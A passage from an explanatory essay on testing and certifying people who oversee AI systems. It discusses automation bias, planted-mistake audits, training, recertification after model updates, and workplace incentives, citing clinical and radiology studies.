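Planted mistakes are especially useful because a real mistake leaves no obvious trace when the overseer misses it. Suppose an overseer reviews 200 cases a day and the software plants one mistake daily. After 50 working days, the overseer will have seen 10,000 cases, with 50 planted mistakes and perhaps 100 real ones, so mistakes would still make up only 1.5 per cent of the work. If the overseer caught 30 of the 50 planted mistakes, the true catch rate would probably be between about 46 and 74 per cent. This estimate is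 imprecise, but it would identify someone who was hardly checking, such as the radiologist who signed CT reports in seconds.

Wrong overrides have to be measured differently. To be 95 per cent confident that someone's rate is below 0.6 per cent, a tester would need them to review about 500 correct outputs and make no wrong overrides. Even a person whose true rate was 0.3 per cent would fail this test 78 per cent of the time. The employer can instead have a second person review the overrides from ordinary work. In the worked example, the second person reviews 258 cases instead of 10,000, which is much less work than the random audits that hospitals use.

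### Does training reduce automation bias?

Training doesn't reliably prevent automation bias, and there is little good evidence on how much it helps. NEJM Clinician summarises a trial with 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy. They worked through six fictional cases and could consult ChatGPT. Its suggestions were correct for one group and contained deliberate, clinically significant errors for the other. About 70 per cent consulted it. The group with errors scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning.

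The trial shows that physicians were still vulnerable after 20 hours of training. But every participant had taken the course, so we don't know whether untrained physicians would have done worse. In the 2024 analysis of chest X-rays, radiologists had also received training on the AI system and seen examples of its predictions. Yet when the AI's estimate of a disease's probability was wrong by more than 80 percentage points, their own estimates were about 17 points less accurate than without the AI.

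Changing the software may help more than warning its users. When researchers in the Milan study added heatmaps showing which parts of the image had influenced the AI, the rate at which radiologists followed wrong advice fell from 36.1 to 17.8 per cent. But the radiologists read the same mammograms in three rounds and always saw the heatmaps in the last one, so familiarity may explain some of the improvement, even though the rounds were at least a month apart. Pesapane also warns, in *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, that a heatmap can make a wrong assessment more convincing.

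Making corrections easier seems worthwhile too. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed AI suggestions while labelling data. They corrected fewer mistakes when a correction took extra effort, and people with a more favourable attitude to AI also corrected fewer. If accepting a draft takes one click but rejecting it means writing a new one, that difference in effort will keep working against what a course on automation bias teaches.

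The most promising training is probably practice on an AI's real mistakes, with immediate feedback of the kind baggage screeners get. An employer could check whether it works by training half of its overseers first and comparing the two groups on new planted mistakes. Pesapane suggests that radiologists write one line whenever they disagree with the AI, and these notes would also provide local examples.

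### When should a certificate expire?

No one has settled how often an AI overseer should be retested, and Langer and colleagues leave the question open. A certificate should probably apply to a particular version of an AI system and expire when that version changes substantially, or after a fixed time if it doesn't.

Even an update that improves the AI can turn a useful overseer into a harmful one. Suppose someone catches 60 per cent of mistakes and wrongly overrides 0.5 per cent of correct outputs. With an AI that makes 100 mistakes in 10,000 cases, this person removes 60 mistakes and adds about 50. If a new version makes only 50 mistakes, the same person removes 30 and still adds about 50. The new version's remaining mistakes may also be harder to spot, which would lower the catch rate.

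Habits of trust can also become outdated. In the older data that Riedl and Weidmann analysed, people differed almost as much in how readily they deferred to the AI as in their own judgement. Riedl and Weidmann therefore expect a person's accuracy with AI to change when the AI's error rate does. Someone who has learnt over months that an AI handles a certain task well may keep trusting it after an update makes it worse at that task.

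Overseers could reasonably take a full test every six months, which is how often Waymo's remote assistants recertify, and a shorter one before working alone with a major new version of the AI. The short test could use about 50 mistakes that the developer or early users had found in that version. If it took half a day and a new version arrived every three months, it would take up about 1 per cent of an overseer's working time. An overseer who starts catching far fewer planted mistakes should take a new test at once. The six-month limit is a judgement rather than a finding, and employers could lengthen it if scores turned out to be stable.

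This works only if the employer knows when the AI has changed. Many companies use models that a supplier runs and can update remotely, so the contract should require the supplier to announce major changes and keep the old version available until enough overseers have passed the new test. An employer can't retest everyone after every update that seems minor, but planting mistakes in their daily work would give some warning if one of these updates had made the AI's mistakes harder to catch.

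### What can a test not fix?

A good score shows what someone can do under the conditions of the test, which may be quite different from those of the job. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), an experiment with AI-assisted pathology, automation bias in its purest form occurred in about 7 per cent of cases. Time pressure didn't make the bias more frequent, though there may have been too few cases to detect an increase. It did seem to make the bias more severe, because people under pressure moved closer to the AI's wrong answer. A test with generous time limits would not detect this effect.

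Paying per case can give even a very capable overseer a reason to rush. If an employer pays $1 per case, someone who spends three minutes on each case earns $20 an hour, while someone who accepts the AI's output after 15 seconds earns $240. A careful overseer would pass the test easily but then have a strong incentive to work faster on the job. Planting mistakes in the AI's output could reveal the rushing, but an employer that profits from the speed may prefer not to do so. Paying by the hour would be a more direct solution.

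Gaube and colleagues note that people are also bad at watching a system attentively for long periods. Overseers' skills fade when they have little to correct. Regular testing would detect this decline, but to reverse it, employers would have to give overseers time to do some cases without AI, which would reduce the savings that led them to buy the AI.

Finally, passing a test doesn't give overseers authority that their employer withholds. If a manager won't let a certified overseer stop the system and the AI harms someone, the certificate may make it easier to blame the overseer. Gaube and colleagues warn that organisations can use overseers as scapegoats in this way. An inspector should therefore test the workplace as well as the person, for example by asking an overseer to stop the system during a planned exercise and timing how long it takes.
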